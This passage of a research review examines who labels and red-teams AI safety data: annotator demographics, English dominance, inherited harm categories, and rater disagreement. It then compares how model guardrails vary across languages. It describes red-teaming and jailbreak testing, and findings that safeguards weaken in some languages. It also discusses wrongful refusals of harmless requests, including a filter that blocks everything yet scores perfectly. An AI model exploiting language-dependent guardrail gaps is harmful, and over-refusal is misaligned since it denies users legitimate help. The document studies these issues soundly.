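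Some annotator pools are very small. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) presents AIMS, a dataset for training safety classifiers, programs that flag harmful requests. Six university students, four men and two women, labelled it as part of their coursework. All were aged about 20 to 25, had a bachelor's degree and were fluent in English. They came from several countries in North America, Europe and Asia.

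To find difficult prompts, the team trained three classifiers on a tenth of an existing English dataset and ran them on the rest. The students labeled prompts that the classifiers gave, on average, a 35 to 65 percent chance of being harmful. For each prompt, they wrote a sentence on what the user wanted and chose one of four levels of harm, typically in about a minute. They could also flag a prompt for removal. The team dropped 222 of the 1,946 labels, mostly because of these flags, which left 1,724 labels on 1,275 prompts.

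With so few people, each one's habits matter a great deal. Ferrao and colleagues divided the 35 to 65 percent range into six bands and gave each student one band. An unusually strict student would have raised the share of harmful labels across a whole band, which would be hard to distinguish from a real difference in the prompts. The team reduced this risk by having everyone label the same 30 prompts before settling the guidelines. On the 225 prompts that more than one student labelled, kappa was 0.55 for safe versus harmful, the same as among Anthropic's reviewers.

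The students disagreed with the prompts' original labels 27.5 percent of the time. For 15.2 percent of the prompts, they chose "harmful" where the original label was "safe", and for 12.3 percent they chose "safe" where it was "harmful". When Ferrao and colleagues trained the same classifier on each set of labels, it scored slightly better on outside data with the students' labels, at 0.811 out of 1 instead of 0.800. Six similar people can evidently produce useful safety data. But other raters labelled the outside data, so the gain can't show how well the classifier would suit people unlike those raters or the students.

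AIMS may not be typical in size, but it is useful here because readers can see exactly who did the labelling. The labellers all had degrees, and none was much over 25.

### What recent system cards disclose

A system card is the report a developer publishes alongside a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a short section on crowd workers. Anthropic hires them through data-work platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack the models. The company commits to fair pay and safe working conditions. The section doesn't give the number of workers or their countries, languages, sex, age or education, although Anthropic published a table of most of these traits for its 2022 red team.

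In the card, Anthropic does acknowledge that Claude's output quality varies by language, and it reports testing the models' general abilities in several languages. It also trained them partly on data that other models had written, and aimed for behaviour that fits a constitution, a document setting out the values Claude should have. As a developer relies more on such methods, the make-up of its crowd workers reveals less about who shaped the model, and it matters more who wrote the constitution.

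OpenAI published a safety overview for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company tested the model on difficult requests from human red-teamers and real use. It also reports that the model applies age limits more consistently for users under 18, so at least one user trait gets specific attention. OpenAI describes internal and external testing of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, in the model's system card. The company also ran new rounds of attacks by automated red-teamers.

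Testing on real requests avoids part of the recruitment problem, because users write the prompts. Such a test still gives the most weight to whoever uses the product most, as a pooled score does. It also leaves out people who tried the product and gave up, as recordings from voice assistants do. A person or model still has to decide which answers were acceptable.

Missing documentation doesn't prove poor coverage. Anthropic's platforms may recruit people in dozens of countries and keep records of them, or they may not, and a reader of the crowd-worker section can't tell which is true. The older papers are also not an entirely fair standard, since each described one experiment, while a modern product draws on many rounds of data collection by different contractors. TIMIT's skew became common knowledge because its makers published the file that showed it. A developer that publishes nothing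 will escape that kind of criticism even if its data are worse.

### The dominance of English

Language is easier to check than demographics because anyone can see which language a published dataset is in. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers on language model safety from major conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024. English received about ten times as much attention as Chinese, and the gap between English and other languages was growing. Of the papers that covered only English, 50.6 percent never named the language they studied.

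The last figure reflects a habit similar to reporting one error rate for everybody. A reader who sees that a method "makes models safer" has to work out that the claim applies to English. Yong and colleagues also looked at 24 leading models with published reports. Twenty supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports described safety work in more than one language.

A survey of papers can't cover what companies do in private, and a developer may train a model on safety data in forty languages without writing about it. But outside researchers produce many of the datasets and tests that developers share, so researchers' focus on English is likely to carry over into products.

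More recent tests have begun to cover other languages, but unevenly. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026, 27 for safety and ten for general ability. Low-resource languages have little digital text to train on. Bengali often counts as one despite having about 230 million native speakers. Only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focused on such languages, compared with nine of the ten ability benchmarks.

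The comparison between safety and ability benchmarks is weaker than it looks because the ten ability benchmarks are not a fair sample of ability tests in general. Mustafa and Wu included them partly as examples of methods that safety researchers could copy. The figure of seven out of 27 safety benchmarks is more informative, because the search deliberately included benchmarks that covered only widely used languages.

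The number of languages covered also doesn't show where the text came from. Native speakers wrote all the material for eight of the 37 benchmarks. Two consisted entirely of translations from English, two consisted entirely of machine-generated text, and the other 25 used a mix of methods. English prompts translated into Bengali may not include the insults, scams or political rumours that Bengali speakers encounter. TIMIT had a similar fault, since its speakers read sentences that other people had chosen.

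Mustafa and Wu scored every benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine traits, such as whether it covers dialects and whether local people helped to check it. Totals ran from 3 to 14 out of 18. The scores involve a lot of judgement. When the second author scored 12 of the benchmarks again, the two sets of marks matched exactly only 51 percent of the time, though they were within one point 92 percent of the time.

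### Who decides what counts as a harm

Raters and testers usually work from categories someone else drew up. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. Nine lived in the United States and the rest in seven other countries. All had a background in computer science. Fifteen were doctoral students, and one was in high school.

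Many of the 22 took their idea of harm from an earlier dataset. Ten reused existing data, sometimes because little else was available and sometimes to make their results comparable with other people's. Two drew their harmful requests from AdvBench, a 2023 collection of 500 attack strings. Another used BeaverTails, which sorts harmful questions into 14 categories, and noticed that many of its entries described the same harmful act in different words. Others filtered their data with automatic tools from OpenAI or Meta, and so adopted those tools' definitions of harm.

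A choice that one team made years ago can spread through many later datasets. Few of the people interviewed questioned the categories they had inherited. One who did removed 100 prompts about copyright from a well-known benchmark because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them.

People who build a dataset from scratch must choose for themselves what to include. One participant's team, which was building a set of prompts about social stigmas, gathered candidates by asking people and reading papers, then kept those that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the US. Another participant, who picked from existing data, favoured requests for illegal advice over fake news about celebrities because he thought the first more serious. Both choices are defensible, but both involved ranking harms on behalf of users who had no say.

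National differences made some judgements difficult. A foreign researcher wasn't sure whether to treat prompts about smoking cannabis as harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. None of the 22 had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science, although several thought it would help.

Participants rarely discussed whose safety was at stake and tended to assess risk for people in general, without considering groups such as teenagers or older adults. Eight had people check at least some results, but most of the eight reported no particular criteria for choosing the checkers. One described his checkers as well educated, with graduate degrees and a good understanding of English.

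These accounts come mainly from universities. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 16 people from industry, but only three agreed to talk. Companies might do this work more carefully, or with clearer ideas about their customers.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work, most of them for technology companies. Only two were women, a smaller share than among the speakers in TIMIT. The interviewees' average age was 26, and more than half had under a year of experience. Some were found through personal referrals, so the group may not be representative of red-teamers in China. However, the researchers link the shortage of women to the wider imbalance in Chinese technology firms.

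In several of these workplaces, managers limited what workers searched for. One man monitored a system that writes comments under social media posts. His team of four received a list of keywords, divided it up and discussed only the words on it. Another man described inventing false reports of weather disasters during a test. His managers first thought the reports might attract attention to the product, then angrily ordered the attacks to stop. He concluded that they wanted the defending team to win.

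Few of the 17 used any research on real users. Red-teaming often took place just before release, when there was little time to rethink how the product might affect people. One company recruited users as testers but chose especially aggressive ones who could act as attackers. Such testers are good at breaking a system, but their tests may reveal little about what goes wrong for everyone else.

Ren and colleagues asked whom the work was meant to protect, and the answers varied widely. One person named people who easily believe misinformation, another named teenagers, and a third named only the customers of the company's shopping platform. Calculating a representation ratio requires a population for the denominator, and these teams had not settled on one.

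### What usage data can supply

A developer can count accounts by country, but it usually has to guess a user's sex, education or dialect. An analyst might infer sex from first names, but this fails for names that men and women share and can't identify anyone who is neither. Counting accounts also undercounts people who share one and overcounts people who have several.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) compares the topics that men and women raised in conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The table shows the gender differences the paper lists. The range is a 95 percent confidence interval in percentage points, and the *q*-value measures how likely a finding is to be a false alarm, adjusted for the number of comparisons.

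| Country | Topic | More common among | Size of the difference | *q*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Programming and technology | Men | 2.8 to 11.3 points | 0.020 |
| Brazil | Jobs and careers | Women | 1.0 to 8.0 points | 0.077 |
| Nigeria | Health | Women | 2.1 to 11.3 points | 0.064 |
| Nigeria | Jobs and careers | Women | 0.7 to 6.4 points | 0.064 |
| Nigeria | Money and earning | Men | 0.3 to 4.4 points | 0.104 |
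| Pakistan | Current affairs | Men | 0.3 to 2.9 points | 0.138 |
| Pakistan | Religion | Men | 0.3 to 4.8 points | 0.224 |

Only the first difference is statistically significant at the common threshold of 0.05, and the last two could easily be due to chance. If the Nigerian result on health is real, women there would make up a larger share of the people affected by mistakes in medical advice than of users overall. A safety dataset could have the right proportion of women among its raters and still contain too few questions about health.

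These figures cover a single product and describe topics, so they can't show what share of users are women. A count of conversations also gives more weight to people who use the chatbot often, just as Anthropic's count of attacks gives more weight to the red-teamers who made the most attacks.

Users can also become raters. As of January 2024, people in 193 countries could give feedback on ChatGPT's answers, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats this as a significant improvement in the diversity of the people providing it. But the number of countries doesn't show how many people in each gave feedback, or how much of it OpenAI used in training.

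### Representation ratios for two red teams

The models that Anthropic's red team attacked in 2022 were experimental and had no public users, so the best available comparison group is the American population, as it was for TIMIT. Anthropic made the same comparison for ethnicity and education. The table extends it to other traits and to the STAR red team, using approximate census figures from around 2021. A dash marks an empty cell, which is not evidence that a group was missing.

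| Group | Share of US population | Anthropic's red team | Ratio | STAR's red team | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 51% | 52.2% | 1.02 | – | – |
| White | 75.8% | 81.7% | 1.08 | 55.3% | 0.73 |
| Black | 13.6% | 8.7% | 0.64 | 24.3% | 1.79 |
| Asian | 6.1% | 2.6% | 0.43 | 7.3% | 1.20 |
| Hispanic | 18.9% | 0.9% | 0.05 | 12.8% | 0.68 |
| No college degree (aged 25 and over) | 67.1% | 34.8% | 0.52 | – | – |
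| Aged 65 or over (share of adults) | 22% | 1.7% | 0.08 | – | – |

Anthropic's red team was almost exactly representative by sex, whereas women's share of TIMIT speakers was 0.59 times their share of the population. People without degrees were underrepresented in both groups, with a ratio of 0.52 in the red team and 0.19 in TIMIT. The red team's lowest ratios were for Hispanic and older people. A proportional sample of 115 Americans would have included about 22 Hispanic people, but the survey found one.

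Anthropic's paper describes white people as slightly overrepresented, which probably understates the difference. The census figure of 75.8 percent includes white Hispanic people, but each respondent seems to have given only one ethnicity, since the answers add up to 115, the number of respondents. Non-Hispanic white people were about 59 percent of the population, which gives a ratio of about 1.38. Some white respondents may also have been Hispanic, in which case the ratio of 0.05 for Hispanic people is too low. The STAR survey let people choose several groups, so the two red teams' figures are only roughly comparable.

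Anthropic's column has another weakness: 209 of the 324 red-teamers didn't answer the survey. The ratios cover only those who did, and could be quite different for the whole team or for the 50 people who wrote most of the attacks.

The skew goes the other way in the STAR column, where Black Americans' share of the red team was nearly 1.8 times their share of the population. This overrepresentation may be useful, because a larger group has a better chance of finding failures that affect its members.

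Both columns would change with a different denominator. For a chatbot that people use in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, residents of those countries have a ratio of zero in both red teams, because every participant lived in the United States. InstructGPT's raters were more international, but the 18 who gave a nationality included only one Indian, one Brazilian and nobody from Nigeria or Pakistan.

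## Studies of whether the rater's or tester's background changes the result

A skewed pool of raters distorts safety data only if other people would have given different answers. The most direct test is to show the same material to people from several groups and compare their judgements.

### Many raters on the same conversations

Most safety datasets have three to five ratings per item, too few to compare groups. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more, using conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. In one set, 123 Americans rated all 350 conversations. The team aimed for equal numbers of raters in twelve groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four ethnic groups. They later dropped 19 raters for careless work, which left 104. In the other set, people in the United States and India gave each of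 990 conversations 60 to 70 ratings.

Raters answered 16 questions about each of the 350 conversations, and a single "yes" to any kind of harm made the rating "unsafe". About 60 percent of the ratings were "safe", 33 percent "unsafe" and 6 percent "unsure".

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed both sets together, with 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. They used multilevel models, which in simplified form look like this:

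$$y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta \cdot x_i + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is rater $i$'s judgement of conversation $j$, $x_i$ lists the rater's traits, $u_i$ is the rater's own strictness, $v_j$ is how bad the conversation is, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains. The term $u_i$ matters because each person rated hundreds of conversations, so without it one very strict woman could make women in general look strict.

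Ethnicity alone had no clear effect on the ratings. Men and women probably rated differently, but the model's estimated probability of a large difference was only 38 percent. Combinations of traits mattered more. East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to rate a conversation unsafe, and South Asian women were less likely than White raters to call one safe. But adding such combinations to the model increased the share of variation explained by its recorded factors only from 28.1 to 29.7 percent. Among those factors, the round of data collection had the largest effect.

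Age had the clearest effect of any single trait, but its direction is uncertain. Homan and colleagues write in the text that each older age group gave about 35 percent fewer "safe" ratings, but they write in a figure caption that "unsafe" ratings fall with age.

### How the mix of raters changes a majority label

Developers often combine several ratings into one label by majority vote. In one of the 350 conversations, the user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Homan and colleagues report that 36 percent of the 25 White raters called it unsafe, compared with 70 percent of the 23 Black raters.

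Suppose a developer had recruited only from these two groups, and that a share $b$ of the pool was Black. More than half would say "unsafe" if

$$0.36(1-b) + 0.70\,b > 0.5, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b > \frac{0.14}{0.34} \approx 0.41$$

The table applies this to several possible pools.

| Pool of Black and White raters | Share who are Black | Share saying "unsafe" | Majority says "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
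| White raters only | 0% | 36% | No |
| Same ratio as the US population | 15% | 41% | No |
| Same ratio as *STAR* | 31% | 46% | No |
| Balanced | 50% | 53% | Yes |
| Black raters only | 100% | 70% | Yes |

A representative pool and a balanced pool would therefore give this conversation opposite labels. A minority recruited in proportion to its share of the population still loses a majority vote. Keeping the two groups' results separate would preserve the difference, as separate error rates do for speech recognisers.

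Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so its gap is not typical. The 34-point difference is about 2.5 times its standard error, and with 350 conversations to choose from, several would show a gap that wide by chance. A real difference is plausible here because the conversation is about lynching, which was a form of violence against Black Americans, but the size of that difference is uncertain.

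The example also shows why one rater can't represent a group. About 30 percent of the Black raters did not call the conversation unsafe, so a developer who recruited one of them at random would have had about a 30 percent chance of missing the majority view. With three Black raters deciding by majority vote, the chance would have been 22 percent, and with nine it would have been 10 percent.

### Beliefs and individual differences

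Ethnicity may predict ratings partly because it is linked to what people believe. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 social media posts, five of them prejudiced against Black people, and fill in questionnaires about their attitudes. On the prejudiced posts, Black raters gave an average offensiveness score of 3.85 out of 5 and White raters 3.59, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Ethnicity made no significant difference to ratings of how racist the posts were.

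Raters' beliefs predicted their scores much better than their race did. Raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs found the same posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. That accounts for about 26 percent of the variation in scores (the correlation squared), while the difference between Black and White raters corresponds to only 1 or 2 percent. A developer could recruit a pool with the right ethnic mix and still get unusual ratings if its members held unusual views for their groups.

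Sap and colleagues' first test used only fifteen hand-picked posts, so they repeated it with 571 posts and 173 raters. Two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black raters scored each post. They used a multilevel model and corrected for multiple comparisons. Raters with more racist beliefs again scored anti-Black posts as less offensive, though the association was weaker than in the first test.

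Other datasets give a mixed picture of how much identity matters:

- *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92 percent of the variation in sexism labels to differences between the tweets. Raters' demographics and unexplained error share the other 8 percent. Gender and age had no significant effect, but ethnicity did.
- *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) tests whether raters' backgrounds can explain posts on which opinion splits into opposing camps. Ethnicity and gender consistently explained part of the split.
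- *Who and What?* (2026) reports that only two rater characteristics predicted toxicity scores in all three splits of the data, and neither was demographic. They were whether the rater was fine with seeing the post and whether the rater wanted it removed.

The last finding is less informative than it sounds. Wanting a post removed is close to judging it toxic, so one answer will predict the other.

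A rater's trait can explain little of the total variation in labels and still change them, as the sexism labels show. Most tweets were plainly sexist or plainly not, so differences between tweets accounted for nearly all the variation. Yet the odds that a Black rater would label a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White rater. If a White rater had a 50 percent chance of calling a tweet sexist, a Black rater would have an 85 percent chance. The mix of raters therefore matters most for borderline items, which are also the items developers most need people to judge.

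### Raters in different countries

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for differences between countries. They searched 1,062 papers and found only eight datasets that recorded raters' demographics and where they came from. They sorted countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, then fitted multilevel models like the one above.

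Age, gender and ethnicity reduced the unexplained variation between raters by about 5 percent on average, and cultural zone reduced it by about the same amount. In six of the eight datasets, zone significantly improved the predictions even after the team adjusted for demographics and corrected for multiple tests. The effect of culture is therefore probably real, but it leaves about 95 percent of the variation between raters unexplained.

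Saakyan and colleagues then merged the zones into four groups, based on whether a country's values were more traditional or secular and whether they emphasized survival or self-expression. They counted the items that exactly one group would probably call unsafe. In most datasets, these were roughly 10 percent of items, and leaving out the objecting group would have produced a "safe" label for them. With a stricter threshold, the figure fell to about 3 percent.

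Small groups can inflate such counts. One post in their published examples appeared to praise Uganda for resisting homosexuality. In countries with secular, self-expressive values, 11 of 15 raters called it harmful, compared with 1 of 5 in countries with secular, survival-oriented values. Across all 20 raters, 60 percent found it harmful. Giving each group equal weight lowers the figure to 47 percent, which changes the majority label. But if two more of the five raters in the smaller group had called the post harmful, the label would have stayed the same.

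The method accepts groups with as few as three raters. With two groups of that size, the team's formula counts an item as culturally sensitive if, for example, two people in one group and nobody in the other call it unsafe. If the groups do not really differ and each person has a one-in-three chance of saying "unsafe", about 19 percent of items would count as culturally sensitive by chance alone. This is close to a worst case, because most of the datasets had many more raters per item. Shuffling the raters between groups at random and counting again would show how much of the 10 percent is noise.

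Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether language models could stand in for missing raters by predicting each cultural group's verdict. On the dataset with raters from all four groups, none of the four models consistently did better than always answering "unsafe".

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, gathered the preferences of 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They set up separate studies for 33 countries so that those with the largest workforces would not dominate, and matched samples in Britain and the United States to the census by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored competing answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The sample still leaned white, Western and educated, and all participants spoke English.

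Participants chose their own topics, so PRISM can show whether different people bring different questions to a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and compared each group's share of a topic with its share of the whole, much like a representation ratio. Their statistics accounted for each person supplying several conversations. Some traits predicted some topics, but people of varied backgrounds raised every topic. The researchers' instructions, such as to discuss a controversial subject or anything at all, also had a significant influence on the topics raised.

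PRISM is weak evidence about whether a rater's background changes the ratings, because each person scored answers in their own conversations. A low score could come from a strict rater or a bad answer. When Saakyan and colleagues reanalysed the data, accounting for demographics reduced the variation between raters by only 2.7 percent.

### Members of the targeted group and outsiders

Members of a group may notice things in remarks about them that other people miss. *STAR* tested this with conversations in which testers had tried to make a chatbot produce hate speech or stereotypes about a randomly chosen group. The researchers normally sent these conversations to raters from the targeted group, but deliberately sent some to outsiders.

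| Type of conversation | Members said it broke the rule | Outsiders said it broke the rule | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Both | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

Members were more likely to object, but the difference was significant only for hate speech. The main text gives the outsiders' combined rate as 30 percent, which seems to be a misprint for 39. But 39 percent is also odd, because a combined rate should lie between the rates for its two parts, and both are 41 percent. The overall gap may therefore be nearer 4 points than 6. The *p*-values are also probably too low, because the test compared simple proportions even though each of the 286 raters judged many conversations.

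The raters' written reasons suggest why the two groups differed. Members objected more often to indirect references and flattering stereotypes, while outsiders objected more often when the chatbot did not challenge a user's offensive remark. Outsiders also more often excused answers that came with a disclaimer.

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, found the opposite tendency. They recruited 828 Americans to rate 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people. Three members of the group and three outsiders judged each post. The two panels' labels differed on 27.5 percent of posts. When they differed, outsiders generally saw harm where members did not, except on posts about Asian people, where members were more likely to see harm.

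The results may differ from those of *STAR* because the material was different. The *ModelCitizens* posts were machine-written statements about groups, many with an invented discussion around them, while *STAR* used long conversations in which testers attacked a chatbot. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that adding members of a group will always make labels stricter.

Panels of three also disagree by chance. If 30 percent of both members and outsiders consider a post toxic, two random panels of three deciding by majority would label it differently 34 percent of the time. Some of the 27.5 percent is surely due to chance, but probably not all of it, because the overall ratings of members and outsiders differed significantly.

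A panel can also be a poor sample of its group. Ninety percent of the Jewish raters were men, and 97 percent of the Black raters were Christian.

Suvarna and colleagues also trained models on the different labels, which the other rating studies did not do. They started with the same open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta each time, trained it further to detect toxic posts, and tested it on 669 posts it had not seen.

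| Labels used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 64.3% |
| Outsiders' labels | 72.3% |
| Majority of members and outsiders | 74.9% |
| Members' labels | 75.2% |

Outsiders' labels alone produced 8.0 of the 10.9 points of improvement. Switching from outsiders to members added 2.9 points, or about 19 posts. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of that gap would be 2.4 points, so chance could explain the gap. A post-by-post comparison might give a clearer answer. The difference between members' labels and the mixed majority was about two posts.

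### No agreed right answer

The *ModelCitizens* test treated group members' labels as the correct answers, which gave an advantage to a model trained on members' labels. The ranking might well have been different if the test had used outsiders' labels instead.

Speech researchers seldom face this choice, because careful listeners mostly agree on a transcript. When a listener in India in Singh and colleagues' study misheard a Southern speaker, the listener's version was wrong, and it would still have been wrong if many similar listeners had agreed with it.

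Disagreements about safety are harder to settle. In DICES, Google's safety experts and the majority of the crowd gave different labels to 34 percent of the 350 conversations. For 30 percent, the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". Either group could reasonably claim to be right, because the experts had helped write the company's rules and knew them better, while the crowd was more like the people who would use the chatbot.

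Low agreement is common even in carefully built datasets. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes 31,980 ratings of 1,000 generated images and their prompts, spread almost evenly over 30 demographic groups. Overall agreement was only 0.24, on a scale interpreted like kappa. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness or confusing instructions. For example, raters in *STAR* disagreed about whether a story that contains a stereotype promotes it, which clearer rules could have resolved. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet fully separate such noise from sincere differences of opinion.

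Homan and colleagues looked for unreliable raters partly by flagging those who disagreed unusually often with the other raters. They then checked each flagged rater by hand, but a filter that automatically removed raters who often disagreed could discard the people a diverse pool was meant to include.

Having too few raters from a group can change which answers count as correct, whereas having too few recordings makes a speech recogniser worse at producing answers that everyone accepts as correct. Collecting more ratings from the same pool makes the label more certain, but it can't show what an absent group would have said. Someone therefore has to decide whose judgement counts as correct before a developer can report an error rate for a group of users.

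### Whether testers' backgrounds change what they find

A tester's background could also matter by leading them to try attacks that nobody else would. *STAR* had 225 testers and assigned half of the attacks on each group to members of that group. Members got the model to break the assigned rule in 26 percent of attempts, compared with 29 percent for outsiders, a difference that could be chance (*p* = 0.30). When breaking any rule counted, members succeeded more often, in 41 percent of attempts compared with 35 percent, but this could also be chance (*p* = 0.10).

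This is good evidence that membership in the targeted group gave testers no large advantage at a set task. But the instructions told every tester which rule to attack and which group to target. If a varied team is useful mainly for choosing what to look for, the design of *STAR* removed much of that benefit.

Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, gave testers more freedom. The researchers worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab, mostly avoiding the largest cities. After workshops on AI safety, 524 participants spent up to twelve weeks looking for prompts that made image generators produce harmful images. They submitted 26,139 examples, which local supervisors checked. The researchers compared these with 3,025 examples from Adversarial Nibbler, an earlier online contest that used the same submission form. More than half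 of the contest's participants were probably from North America.

Local testers often relied on their knowledge of the place to find problems. When asked for an Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery, a model drew a white man operating on a sheep, although the Ewe are a West African people. Other models showed the Hindu goddess Saraswati with a guitar instead of a veena, or put scenes from the festival of Holi in images of Diwali. In Ghana, a tester objected to a man waving with his left hand, which is impolite there. Someone without this knowledge could see nothing wrong with several of these images.

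The claim that such harms were new rests mainly on testers' comments. When none of the form's categories fitted, testers could choose "Other" and explain. About 15 percent of submissions had such comments. A language model grouped them by theme, and two researchers read the groups and compared them with existing lists of harms. They found breaches of religious rules, local laws and taboos that the form's categories did not cover. They left Nigeria out of this analysis because only 0.3 percent of its submissions had comments.

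That method can show that the standard categories were too narrow, but not that outsiders would have missed the same harms, because no group of outsiders received the same workshops, time and encouragement to draw on local culture. The contest's organisers had also noted images that broke religious food rules. Only 83 prompts appeared in both collections, but people writing freely rarely choose identical words, so the small overlap is weak evidence that the collections contain different kinds of harm.

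The contest even did better on one measure, with about 74 percent of its prompts mentioning something specific to a culture, compared with 58 percent of the local testers' prompts. The contest's references were more often to art, while the local testers' covered a wider range, including food, rituals and places. One person contributed a large part of the contest's data, so the comparison partly reflects that person's interests.

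The participants were all university students, who were probably younger, better educated and more familiar with Western media than most people around them. A student in Kano, Nigeria, may know local customs well but still overlook what would trouble an older trader or a farmer.

Some of the reported harms are also debatable. One tester asked for a picture of a monitor lizard inside an Indian house, then objected because people there consider it a bad omen. Others asked for pictures of pet peacocks, which Indian law forbids people to keep. In both cases the model drew what the testers requested. Rastogi and colleagues count these as mismatches between local norms and standard safety rules, but don't say what the model should have done instead.

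## How model safety varies with the user's language, dialect and identity

The argument's fifth premise is that models are less safe or less useful for groups that had little part in the data. Researchers test this by comparing what models do for different users. Raters from different backgrounds sometimes label the same answer differently, but that doesn't show that the finished model treats its users differently.

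A model can make two kinds of error. It can answer a harmful request that it should have refused, or it can refuse a harmless one. Each error has its own rate:

$$\text{harmful-answer rate} = \frac{\text{harmful requests answered}}{\text{all harmful requests}}$$

$$\text{wrongful-refusal rate} = \frac{\text{harmless requests refused}}{\text{all harmless requests}}$$

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests, even though it would also refuse every harmless one. Something similar happened in *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 models on requests that break government or company rules. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores because a filter blocked every request before it reached the model. Those scores don't show how often the same filter would block a harmless request, in English or any other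 language.

### Harmful answers in different languages

Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that models gave more harmful answers in languages with little digital text, such as Swahili, Bengali and Javanese. Tests published in 2026 had more mixed results.

Naphade and colleagues wrote their requests in English and had a language model translate them into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. A refusal scored 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5, and full compliance 0. Excluding the two models behind the filter, there were twelve models, of which seven scored lower over all four languages combined than in English, two scored the same and three scored slightly higher.

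The published gaps are a little too small, because the four-language average includes English. Each language had the same number of requests, so the average for the other three is

$$N = \frac{4A - E}{3}$$

where $E$ is the English score and $A$ is the score over all four languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the widest gap, with 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall. Its score in the other three languages was therefore about 0.49, a drop of 0.16 instead of 0.12. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell only from 0.91 to 0.88, and DeepSeek R1 rose from 0.45 to 0.49. Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese all have plenty of digital text, so these results can't settle what happens in Swahili.

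A larger test did include Swahili, Javanese and Bengali. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models on 315 requests, each in ten languages. The models ran at up to four settings, which mainly control how random the answers are. Each of the 61 combinations of model and setting answered every request ten times in each language, for a total of about 1.9 million answers.

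Harmful-answer rates ranged from 2.3 to 28.1 percent. English had the highest rate overall and in 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 from Grok and all four from DeepSeek. Grok's average rate was 22.0 percent in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. GPT models more often fit the older pattern, with their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

The count of 22 makes the reversal look more widespread than it is, because several configurations of one model are not independent evidence. The 16 Grok configurations probably come from four models, and the four DeepSeek ones from a single model. On a second collection of requests, English was again worst for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but these included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones than before. The reversal seems real, but it depends on the model and partly on the requests.

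Grok's lower harmful-answer rate in Bengali may partly reflect wrongful refusals, so it doesn't necessarily mean that Grok serves Bengali speakers better. Zhang and colleagues had another model check the 315 supposedly harmful requests, and it rated 45 of them harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asked how to stop criminals from using the user's credit card details. Refusing these requests still counted as safe.

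Both tests relied on a language model to score the answers. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), people also scored the answers, and their judgement took precedence. Government bodies from eight countries and the European Union tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7 percent of the other's. Results were generally a little worse in other languages than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 percent.

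On requests for private information, however, English did worse than the best other language by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. In Kiswahili (Swahili), the two models' results differed by up to 31 points in the same category, so a speaker's safety depended heavily on the model they used. Both models are now old, and most of the results come from a single run.

### Requests that are harmful only in some places

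Translated requests can miss local harms, so *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) started with those harms. Teams for Bangladesh, India, South Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan wrote requests based on local laws, religions and customs. They wrote most of them in English, and native speakers translated them. The collection has 6,448 prompts in eight languages.

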